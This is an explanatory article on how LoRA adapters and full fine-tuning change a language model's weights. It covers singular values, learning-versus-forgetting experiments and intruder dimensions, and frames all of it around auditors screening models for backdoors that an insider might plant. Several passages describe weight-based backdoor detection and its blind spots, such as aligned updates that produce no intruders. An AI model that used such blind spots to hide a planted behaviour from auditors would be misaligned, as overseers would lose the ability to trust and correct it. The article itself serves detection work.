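# Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning: what each leaves in a model's weights, and whether it can reveal a planted behaviour

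## Weight updates, low-rank adapters and singular values

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. Developers first train the model on a large amount of general text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, writes code or does some other specific job. Two common methods are full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small add-on called an adapter.

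Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning both change a model's weight matrices, and anyone who has the model from before and after training can compute the difference exactly. The practical question is how much that difference reveals about how the developer trained the model and what the training taught it. The answer matters most to an auditor when an insider may have misused authorised access to the training process to plant a hidden behaviour.

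### The update and the adapter

Llama-type models, a widely used open family, have seven large matrices in each layer. Four belong to the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and three to the feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each position separately. Each matrix maps one list of numbers to another. If W₀ is one of these matrices before fine-tuning and W is the same matrix afterwards, the update is ΔW = W − W₀. A fine-tuned model has one update for every matrix that training changed.

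Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a hypothesis about ΔW. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and a matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns can have a rank as high as 4096. They supposed that the update needed for a new task has a much lower rank than that, so they forced it to have one:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r is a small number that the developer picks before training. An input of n numbers passes through A, which reduces it to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers into m outputs. Whatever training does to A and B, their product cannot act in more than r independent directions. (The letters are not standard. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, write the same product as AB.)

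For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter with r = 16 trains 131,072 (4096 × 16 in B and 16 × 4096 in A), or 0.78% as many. On GPT-3, with r = 4 and adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350GB to 35MB. The adapter grows in proportion to r. At r = 2048, B and A together hold as many numbers as the 4096 by 4096 matrix, but their product can reach only half the matrix's maximum rank. If every matrix in the model has an adapter with r equal to that matrix's rank, LoRA can represent roughly anything that full fine-tuning can.

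Being able to represent the same update does not mean that training will arrive at it. At the start A holds random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, worked out what happens next under plain gradient descent. Let G be the gradient, which records for each entry of the matrix how fast the model's error rises as that entry rises, and let η be the size of the training step. After one step the updates are:

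- Full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG
- LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

Here A₀ is the random starting value of A. A does not change in the first step because its gradient is multiplied by B, which is still zero. Full fine-tuning and LoRA compute the same G from the same examples, but LoRA's first update keeps only the part of G that acts on the r random input directions in A₀.

The adapter's update is multiplied by α/r, so the scale α sets how strongly the adapter counts. Hu and colleagues saw α as little more than a second learning rate. They fixed it at the first r they tried, and divided by r to avoid retuning whenever r changed. But α has turned out to matter more than that. With α fixed at 8, the multiplier falls from 1/2 at r = 16 to 1/32 at r = 256, so high-rank adapters count for very little. Biderman and colleagues found that setting α = 2r, which holds the multiplier at 2 for every rank, was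 crucial at high ranks. In their tests at r = 256, α = 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared α = 8 with α = 2r on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and got about the same task accuracy from both, but the updates trained with α = 8 had a much smaller effective rank. Two adapters can therefore have the same cap r and the same test score but differ in shape because of α alone, which makes it harder to read a difference in shape as a sign of bad intent.

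### Singular values in a 2 by 2 example

A matrix with sixteen million entries is too large to understand by reading them. The singular value decomposition (SVD) instead describes a matrix by how it transforms its inputs.

The matrix with rows (6, −4) and (8, 3) turns the input (1, 0) into (6, 8), which has length 10, and turns (0, 1) into (−4, 3), which has length 5. The two inputs are at right angles, and so are the two outputs, since 6 × (−4) + 8 × 3 = 0. The matrix therefore combines two independent mappings. One stretches (1, 0) by 10 and points the result along (0.6, 0.8), and the other stretches (0, 1) by 5 and points the result along (−0.8, 0.6). Any other input is a mixture of these two inputs, and the matrix stretches it by a factor between 5 and 10.

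The numbers 10 and 5 are the singular values of the matrix. The unit-length input and output directions that go with them are its singular directions (most papers say "singular vectors"), and the list of singular values, largest first, is its spectrum. The input directions in this example lie along the axes, but in general they can point anywhere and a computer has to find them. A matrix of any shape can be decomposed this way as M = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal.

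The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. An update from an adapter with r = 16 has at most 16, while a 4096 by 4096 matrix can have up to 4096.

### Size, spread and direction

Three measurements recur in the research on fine-tuned weights.

The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared singular values have the same sum. In the example, 36 + 16 + 64 + 9 and 10² + 5² both equal 125, so the norm is about 11.2. Larger matrices have larger norms simply because they have more entries, so *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of adapters with planted behaviours, divides the norm by the square root of the number of entries. This gives the typical size of a single entry, which was only around 0.0002 in that study's harmless adapters.

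The participation ratio measures spread, as an effective count of the directions that carry the update. The usual formula is:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values. Sixteen equal singular values give a participation ratio of 16. One singular value of 10 with fifteen of 1 gives about 1.3, although the rank is 16 in both cases. Some authors use the singular values in place of their squares, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

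Cosine similarity compares two directions. For vectors of unit length, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers often ignore the sign, because flipping an input direction together with its output direction leaves the matrix unchanged. A low similarity can be misleading in high dimensions. If the original matrix's singular directions span the whole space, any "new" direction is a combination of them, but it can mix so many that its similarity with each one is low. Shuttleworth and colleagues show that in n dimensions the best match can be as low as 1/√n, which is 0.71 for n = 2 and 1/64, or about 0.016, for n = 4096. A direction picked at random in 4096 dimensions typically has a best match of only about 0.06.

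### The spectrum of the update and the spectrum of the updated matrix

A researcher who reports on "the spectrum" of a fine-tuned model may mean the singular values of ΔW or those of W₀ + ΔW. Neither list determines the other. Let W₀ be the example matrix, with spectrum 10, 5, and add four different updates to it:

| Rows of ΔW | Spectrum of ΔW | Rows of W₀ + ΔW | Spectrum of W₀ + ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
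| (3, 0), (4, 0) | 5, 0 | (9, −4), (12, 3) | 15, 5 |
| (0, −4), (0, 3) | 5, 0 | (6, −8), (8, 6) | 10, 10 |
| (−3, 0), (−4, 0) | 5, 0 | (3, −4), (4, 3) | 5, 5 |
| (4, 4), (−8, 2) | 8.9, 4.5 | (10, 0), (0, 5) | 10, 5 |

Three of the updates have the same spectrum but produce different results because they point in different directions relative to W₀. The update in the bottom row has a norm of 10, close to W₀'s 11.2, yet it leaves the singular values unchanged and alters only the output directions. The strongest output direction moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), a cosine similarity of 0.6. An auditor who checked only the singular values of the updated matrix would miss this change.

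Something close to this happens in real models. Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on up to 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of Python code, and took the SVD of W₀, W and ΔW. For one 4096 by 4096 attention matrix, W and W₀ had very similar spectra. Their singular values fell slowly, and about 2,000 singular directions were needed to account for 90% of the variance (the sum of the squared singular values). The spectrum of ΔW had much the same shape, but with smaller singular values. Across the model, the number of directions needed to account for 90% of the variance in ΔW was already 10 to 100 times a typical adapter's rank at the earliest checkpoint they examined, after 0.25 billion tokens.

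The two training methods leave very different ΔW, but it is less clear how much this difference reflects what the model learned. The same researchers added faint random noise to a weight matrix and got similar spectra, so a high-rank update need not mean that the model learned thousands of separate things. They also analysed only long training runs on raw code, and they acknowledge that shorter training on questions and answers might give lower ranks.

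An adapter's update ΔW has at most r non-zero singular values, while the fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW still has thousands, nearly all of them inherited from W₀. Research on intruder dimensions, which are singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the original ones, concerns W₀ + ΔW. Researchers have used statistics of ΔW to screen adapters for backdoors (planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger). A result about the singular values of one matrix cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

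### What an auditor can compute

Before deployment, developers often merge an adapter into the model. They compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store the result, which runs as fast as the original model. The merged weights don't store B and A separately, so the measurements an auditor can make depend on which files still exist.

| Files in hand | Spectrum of ΔW | Spectrum of W₀ + ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | Yes | No |
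| Adapter and original weights | Yes | Yes |
| Merged and original weights | Yes, up to rounding | Yes |
| Merged weights only | No | Yes, with no original to compare |

The singular values of an adapter's update BA can be computed from the small matrices B and A, without forming the full product. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard method for this. It splits B into a matrix with perpendicular, unit-length columns times an r by r remainder, does the same with the transpose of A, and multiplies the first remainder by the transpose of the second. The r by r result has the same non-zero singular values as BA, because the matrices set aside preserve lengths and angles. For r = 16, this reduces a 4096 by 4096 problem to a 16 by 16 one. The paper's formula omits the factor α/r, which scales all the singular values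 equally. This doesn't affect measures of shape, but it does change norms, so an auditor would have to restore the factor to compare norms between adapters with different settings.

The spectrum of W₀ + ΔW cannot be computed from the adapter alone, because it depends on how the update lines up with W₀, as the table of small matrices showed. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) computes it from W₀ and the adapter by adapting an established method for revising a known SVD after a low-rank change. The adapted method gives all the singular values and directions of the updated matrix, and their overlaps with the original directions, with little enough computation to allow 9,840 scans of individual layers.

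If the adapter is no longer available but the original weights are, subtracting them from the merged model's weights recovers ΔW. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes the update as "no longer recoverable" when an adapter has been merged into a base model. That holds for someone who downloads a merged model and cannot obtain the exact original. A developer investigating its own training runs should have the original, and so should still be able to recover the update.

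Subtracting one checkpoint from another does not recover everything about an adapter. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves BA unchanged, so the factors cannot be worked out from the product, and any statistic that compares the size of B with the size of A requires the adapter itself. Rounding in the stored weights can also leave a tail of tiny singular values where there should be exact zeros. The difference also combines all the changes made between the two checkpoints. In one experiment, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a model on six tasks in turn, merging the adapter and starting a new one after each. The difference between the first and last versions of such a model can have a rank of up to 6r, and it does not show where one stage ended and the next began.

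The hardest case is when the auditor has the merged weights but not the original ones. The auditor can compute the spectrum of W but cannot tell which part of it came from fine-tuning. Even the adapter's rank is hard to determine from a single merged matrix, as Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) point out in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. Other merged models fine-tuned from the same original can help. Subtracting one from another cancels the original weights and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. With several such models, Horwitz and colleagues could estimate the original weights to high precision. An auditor with that estimate can subtract it from the merged weights to approximate the fine-tuning update.

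## How much each method learns and forgets

Full fine-tuning and LoRA leave different updates in the weights, and the resulting models can also have different abilities. Biderman and colleagues base the claim in their paper's title, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", on a large set of experiments with a single model. Later work supports the claim in some settings and finds no difference in learning in others.

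### The experiments on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming and on maths, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each. In continued pretraining, a model trains on raw text from one subject and learns to predict the next token, much as in its original training. The researchers used Python code from GitHub for programming and OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for maths. They trained on up to 20 billion tokens of each, repeating part of OpenWebMath because it has only 14.7 billion. In instruction tuning, a model trains on questions paired with answers, and the datasets are far smaller. The researchers used 73 million tokens of programming exercises and 103 million tokens of reworded maths problems, and made up to 16 passes (epochs) through them.

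On each dataset, the researchers compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all seven large matrices in every layer. They searched for the best learning rate for each method separately, because the two methods need very different rates and a shared one would have put one method at a disadvantage. They also trained a separate model for each length of training, to see how learning and forgetting changed with longer training.

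HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, measured learning on code. The model wrote 50 programs for each task, and its score was the share of programs that passed all the task's tests. For maths, the test was 1,319 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The retained score in the table below is the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge). A lower retained score means the model forgot more.

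| Training data | Task score, full | Task score, LoRA | Retained score, full | Retained score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (r = 64) |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Maths, instruction tuning | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

The LoRA figures are for r = 256 except where marked. The task scores are the best each method reached, and the scores within a row do not all come from the same checkpoint.

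In continued pretraining, the gap in learning widened as the data grew. The best adapter needed all 20 billion tokens of code to reach 22.4% on HumanEval, while full fine-tuning reached 21.8% after 4 billion. The final gap of 3.9 points is only about six of the 164 HumanEval tasks, which would be weak evidence by itself. But after the first billion tokens the scores were clearly ordered by rank, and the maths results had the same pattern. The best adapter trained on OpenWebMath peaked at 20.3%, below the 22.4% that full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion tokens.

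In instruction tuning, LoRA's performance depended on its rank. After four epochs on the programming exercises, r = 16 scored 35.8%, r = 64 scored 41.7% and r = 256 scored 49.8%, which matched the best result from full fine-tuning. Most LoRA papers use ranks between 8 and 64, so this match required an unusually large adapter. When the researchers sampled more varied programs and counted how often at least one of k attempts passed, full fine-tuning still beat r = 256 for every k below 64. On the maths problems, r = 64 came close to full fine-tuning, with 62.4%, but LoRA needed more passes through the data. Full fine-tuning reached 64.1% after two epochs, while r = 256 took eight to reach its peak of 63.4%.

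These results seem to conflict with earlier reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning, including the one by Hu and colleagues that introduced the method. Biderman and colleagues think the earlier tasks were too easy to show a difference between the methods. In many of them, a model had to sort sentences into a few categories, which a modern model does with little training. Biderman and colleagues also found that even low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, maths and general knowledge when trained on the Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of conversations and other instruction data.

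### Forgetting, and what learning costs

Instruction tuning caused more forgetting than continued pretraining, code caused more than maths, and longer training tended to make it worse. On code, full fine-tuning forgot substantially more than adapters of any rank. On maths, a high-rank adapter (r = 256) forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, with retained scores differing by 0.3 points after continued pretraining and 0.8 after instruction tuning. Much of the evidence that adapters forget less therefore comes from code.

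Biderman and colleagues also tested whether common ways of restraining training would limit forgetting as adapters do. They repeated full fine-tuning on the programming exercises with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and with attention dropout, which randomly switches off some connections in the attention part during training. These models forgot roughly as much as those from plain full fine-tuning, while an adapter with r = 256 learned as much as any of them and forgot less. They tried only two settings of each technique, so stronger restraint might have worked better.

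LoRA also kept the models' answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. When each model wrote 50 programs for the same task, the original model produced the most distinct programs, the fully fine-tuned models produced the fewest, and the LoRA models fell in between. This is a crude measure of variety because it counts two programs as different even if only one character differs.

None of this settles whether LoRA has a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, because a model that barely changes will barely forget. The useful comparison is between models that have learned the same amount. To make it, Biderman and colleagues plotted each model's task score against its retained score and joined the points for each method in order of training length. If one method's curve lies above the other's, that method learns more for the same amount of forgetting.

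On code, LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. In continued pretraining, it forgot less than full fine-tuning at any HumanEval score that both methods reached, but it needed more tokens to reach those scores and never reached the highest ones. In instruction tuning, LoRA with rank 256 scored about the same as full fine-tuning and forgot less.

On maths, full fine-tuning had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA. In continued pretraining, the two methods' curves roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning had used 4 billion tokens. Its GSM8K score then rose well above LoRA's with no extra forgetting, and it finished nine points ahead with almost the same retained score. In instruction tuning, the curves were close, with full fine-tuning slightly ahead.

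The likely reason is that the datasets differ in how far they are from what the model already knew. Python code differs a lot from ordinary prose, so full fine-tuning on it can damage the model's handling of prose, and an adapter limits the damage. OpenWebMath contains plenty of mathematical notation but also many full English sentences, and language-detection software classified 99.7% of a sample as English. Training on it disturbs the model's other abilities very little under either method, so an adapter has little damage to prevent but still slows learning. Biderman and colleagues use the smaller shift to explain why low ranks suffice for maths problems, and they note that the mostly English OpenWebMath caused the least forgetting. However, they did not vary the size of the shift in a controlled way. They had only two datasets for each subject, and each of the four showed a different pattern,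 so they found it hard to say whether the trade-offs differ in any fundamental way.

### Models with the same task accuracy

On the programming exercises, LoRA with r = 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. This is evidence against the idea that LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. Shuttleworth and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) looked for the same effect across more tasks.

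Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions are duplicates. They used full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters of six ranks from 1 to 64. To measure forgetting, they tested how well each model could still predict words in a sample of the kinds of text RoBERTa was originally trained on. Full fine-tuning reduced this ability more than LoRA did on all six tasks.

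The accuracies are close enough to make this a fair test in most cases. On four of the tasks, every adapter finished within 1.1 percentage points of full fine-tuning. On two tests of common-sense reasoning, r = 64 fell 3.7 and 3.3 points short, so the sceptic's explanation remains possible for that rank on those two tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues also report less forgetting in Llama-2-7B, but they used the models that Biderman and colleagues had trained, so they were re-examining the same evidence.

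They show that LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning without having learned less. They also conclude that forgetting less is a characteristic of LoRA itself, which is too strong as a general rule. Full fine-tuning had a slight advantage at similar accuracy on the maths instruction data, and in their own experiments a high enough learning rate made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning.

### When LoRA learns as much

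*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, is a broader comparison of how well the two methods learn. It covers Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512, with a search over learning rates in every condition. The researchers trained for one epoch on Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. They measured log loss, which is how badly a model predicts the tokens in the data, rather than test scores.

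High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first but then improved more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that an adapter matches full fine-tuning until the data contain more information than the adapter can hold.

A rough calculation shows how far this explains the earlier results. Previous research, which Thinking Machines Lab cites, found that networks can store about two bits per weight. Memorising text takes around one bit per token, which overstates what a model needs in order to learn the general patterns. In Llama-2-7B, adapters on all seven matrices in each layer have about 2.5 million weights for every unit of rank, which gives these capacities:

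| Rank | Adapter weights | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion bits |

The 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining amount to about 20 billion bits, roughly 16 times the capacity of the largest adapter, r = 256. By this estimate, that adapter would fill up after about 1.3 billion tokens, which fits well with Biderman and colleagues' finding that the ranks separated clearly after the first billion. The estimate works less well for the programming exercises. They amount to 73 million bits, less than a quarter of the capacity of the r = 64 adapter, yet that adapter scored eight points below full fine-tuning.

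The difference in measurement may explain some of this. A program fails if one line is wrong, so two models with nearly the same log loss could differ in how many working programs they write. Biderman and colleagues also trained for several epochs, while Thinking Machines Lab mostly trained for one. The lab considers it an open question how much capacity supervised learning needs, and a developer who wants LoRA to match full fine-tuning on code can't rely on the bit count alone.

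The clearest result came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems, and found that adapters of rank 1 reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning, within the noise in the results. With Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of maths problems, the learning curves for adapters of different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical. Models trained with either method learned to check their own work and backtrack from mistakes.

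We would expect this from the capacity argument. The model gets only one reward per answer, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long, and that reward carries about one bit if answers are marked only right or wrong. The MATH training used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it supplied at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the same model has around 3 million weights. The argument applies to policy gradient methods, and other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more information from each answer.

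A rank-1 update to each matrix was enough to teach a model a different way of working through maths problems, so an auditor should not treat the rank of an update as a measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

Thinking Machines Lab did not measure forgetting, so "without regret" refers only to learning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of one of its training libraries, repeats the lab's finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. This figure is based on the number of multiplications per token. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning needs 3N² and LoRA of rank r needs 2N² + 6Nr. With N = 4096, LoRA's share is 67% at r = 16 but 79% at r = 256, the rank that Biderman and colleagues recommend if memory allows. They also found that with standard software LoRA tended to run slower than full fine-tuning at a fixed batch size,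 so fewer multiplications may not make training faster.

Tastan's *LoFT*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, modifies the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights, to narrow the performance gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and LoFT projects these averages into the adapter's low-rank space so that each step is closer to the one full fine-tuning would take. Tastan reports that this substantially narrows the gap, which implies that ordinary LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning in at least some of the settings tested.

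### How much plain LoRA still forgets

LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning and still forget a lot. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K for 15 epochs with rank-16 adapters, and measured forgetting with the same three multiple-choice tests as Biderman and colleagues. They compared plain LoRA with LaLoRA, their variant, which penalises changes to the adapter weights that the model's existing abilities depend on most.

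LaLoRA estimates this dependence before fine-tuning begins. It runs a few examples from outside the new task through the model and records, for each adapter weight, the square of the gradient. A large value Fᵢ means that a small change in weight i would have a large effect on the model's predictions for those examples. Training then minimises:

task loss + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since B starts at zero, a change in A alone has no effect on the output, so every weight in A has Fᵢ = 0 and the penalty falls entirely on B. The most important tenth of the adapter weights moved about 110 times less under LaLoRA than under plain LoRA.

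| Model and method | GSM8K | Retained score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, plain LoRA | 24.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LaLoRA (λ = 1,000) | 24.0% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain LoRA | 34.9% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LaLoRA (λ = 5,000) | 40.9% | 70.6% |

With the smaller model, LaLoRA kept four more points of general ability than plain LoRA at about the same GSM8K score. With the larger model, it kept nine more and also learned the task better. Much of the forgetting under plain LoRA was therefore unnecessary for learning the task. A simpler penalty that treats all the adapter weights alike could preserve just as much general ability in the smaller model, but at the strength needed to do so, the GSM8K score fell to 18.4%.

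The comparison slightly favours LaLoRA, because Sliwa and colleagues drew the examples for the penalty from the same three datasets they used to measure forgetting. When they computed the penalty from WinoGrande alone as a check, forgetting still fell on all three tests. They had no fully fine-tuned model for comparison, so their results show that a model trained with plain LoRA can lose several points on tests of general ability, but not whether full fine-tuning would have caused more forgetting.

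### The conditions for learning less and forgetting less

How much LoRA learns depends on both data size and rank. With billions of tokens, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning at every rank that Biderman and colleagues tried. With tens of millions of tokens, it learned less on code unless the rank was high, and only slightly less on maths. Higher-rank adapters also forgot more, both in these experiments and in those of Sliwa and colleagues, so raising the rank gives up some of LoRA's protection against forgetting. If a developer raises the rank until LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning, it may also forget nearly as much, as happened with maths at r = 256. LoRA's best case is code instruction tuning, where at the same rank it learned as much as full fine-tuning and kept much of its advantage in forgetting.

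The learning rate can create or hide a difference between the methods. Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab both found that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines Lab put the best ratio at 9.8, though it has no adequate theory of why the ratio is so steady. It suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs of under roughly a hundred steps. A study that used the same rate for both methods could therefore report that LoRA learns less only because the adapter was undertrained.

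The two groups disagree about whether the scale α should grow with the rank. Biderman and colleagues found that it had to, while Thinking Machines Lab kept it at 32 for every rank and could not improve on that. The way an adapter starts training partly explains the disagreement. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, so (α/r)BA is α times the average of the pieces. In the first step of training, each piece changes by the same expected amount whatever the rank, and so does their average. Thinking Machines Lab found that early learning curves for different ranks were so close that it suspected a bug. The curves separated later, so a fixed α may do more harm in longer training. Biderman and colleagues found α = 512 much better than α = 32 in a direct comparison at r = 256, where they trained for four epochs on the programming exercises.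 Thinking Machines Lab mostly trained for one epoch, and on other data.

Batch size, the number of examples processed before each weight update, can also matter. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can usually avoid the problem by using them.

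Which matrices get adapters affects learning more than how many weights the adapters have. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on attention matrices, and many later studies did the same. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on attention alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, even though both had about the same number of weights. Biderman and colleagues also found that the feed-forward matrices accounted for most of the gains. Restricting LoRA to attention makes it learn less but doesn't guarantee that it forgets little. Sliwa and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer, and their plain LoRA models still lost several points of general ability.

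## New singular directions in adapter-trained weights

LoRA and full fine-tuning can give a model the same test score while changing its weight matrices in very different ways. When Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Python code, the singular values of its weight matrices barely changed, but the updates had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

Both can be true because rank counts directions regardless of their strength. By Weyl's inequality, an update cannot move any singular value of a matrix by more than the update's own largest singular value. An update with a Frobenius norm of 10 that acts in a single direction has a largest singular value of 10, so it can move a singular value of the original matrix by as much as 10. If the same norm is spread evenly over 400 directions, the update has 400 times the rank, but each of its singular values is only 0.5, so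 it cannot move any singular value of the original by more than 0.5.

Biderman and colleagues' test with faint random noise works the same way. They took two 1,000 by 1,000 random matrices and added 0.1 times the second to the first. The second matrix has full rank, but the singular values of the sum should be only about 0.5% larger than those of the first matrix, since √(1² + 0.1²) is about 1.005.

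In Llama-2-7B, the rank of the updates rose as training went on. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. Shorter runs also produce updates spread across many directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the updates had an effective rank above 400 out of a possible 768. (Effective rank is another count of the directions that carry an update, based on the entropy of its singular values.) *The Intruder Threshold* reports participation ratios of roughly 385 for Qwen2.5-7B and 345 for Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning. These measures are not interchangeable, but all of them are far higher for full fine-tuning than the usual adapter ranks of 8 to 64.

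An adapter's update, ΔW, is limited to at most r directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues studied how this limit affects the fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW. They found that some of its strongest singular directions resembled none in the original matrix, and named these intruder dimensions.

### Counting intruder dimensions

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the singular directions of W₀, and let yⱼ be the jth singular direction of the fine-tuned matrix W, in order of singular value. Shuttleworth and colleagues define yⱼ as an intruder dimension if and only if:

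maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

In other words, every original direction has a cosine similarity with yⱼ below the threshold ε. The cosine should be taken as an absolute value, as in *The Intruder Threshold*.

The counting algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the SVD of W₀ and of W, and keep the output directions of each.
2. Take the k output directions of W with the largest singular values.
3. Compare each of them with every output direction of W₀, including the weakest.
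4. Add one to the count whenever all of these similarities are below ε.
5. Repeat for every weight matrix in the model and add up the counts.

Shuttleworth and colleagues usually set k = 10 and reported results over a range of ε. Step 3 matters because training might strengthen an old direction and move it from 3,000th place to first. That direction still has a match in W₀, so it is not an intruder.

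At ε = 0.5, the smallest matrix that can contain an intruder is 5 by 5. The squares of a direction's cosines with a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1. If every cosine is below 0.5, every square is below 0.25, and it takes at least five of them to reach 1.

Let W₀ have 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Those five numbers are its singular values, and its singular directions lie along the axes. Now let the update add 4 to every entry. This update has rank 1 and a singular value of 20, and its direction is an equal mixture of all five axes. The SVD of the sum gives:

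| Direction of W | Singular value | Best match in W₀ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | Direction 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.6 | Direction 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3.5 | Direction 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2.4 | Direction 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.3 | Direction 5 | 0.87 |

With ε = 0.5, the strongest direction is the only intruder for any k from 1 to 5. The original first and second directions are still present, but in second and third place. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the same kind of shift when they plotted the similarities for real matrices. After LoRA, each intruder moved the directions below it down a place. After full fine-tuning, the top ten directions matched the original top ten almost one to one.

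A strong update does not always create an intruder. Suppose the update instead adds 20 to the top-left entry of W₀. The update again has rank 1 and a singular value of 20. The sum has singular values of 25, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but its singular directions are the same as those of W₀, so the intruder count is zero.

*The Intruder Threshold* includes a similar comparison, which applies synthetic updates of equal norm to about 24 matrices from a Qwen model. Updates concentrated in a random direction produced intruders in every matrix once they were strong enough. Updates aligned with the strongest original directions produced none at any strength. Updates aligned with weaker original directions produced a new leading singular value but no intruder. An auditor who counted only intruders would miss both kinds of aligned update.

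The algorithm can also miss a new direction because it compares only output directions. If the update adds 40 to every entry in the top row of W₀, the strongest output direction of the updated matrix has a similarity above 0.99 to an original one. But the paired input direction has a similarity of at most 0.49 to any original input direction. The algorithm counts no intruders here, so an auditor would need to run it on the input directions as well.

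### Counts by model and rank

Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders in the RoBERTa-base and LLaMA2-7B models they had used to measure forgetting, and in older LLaMA-7B models that other developers had trained to follow instructions. In LLaMA2-7B, adapters had intruders among the top ten directions at ranks up to at least 256. In RoBERTa, adapters of rank 16 or below consistently had them, while those of rank 64 had few or none. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, which makes the definition much easier to meet.

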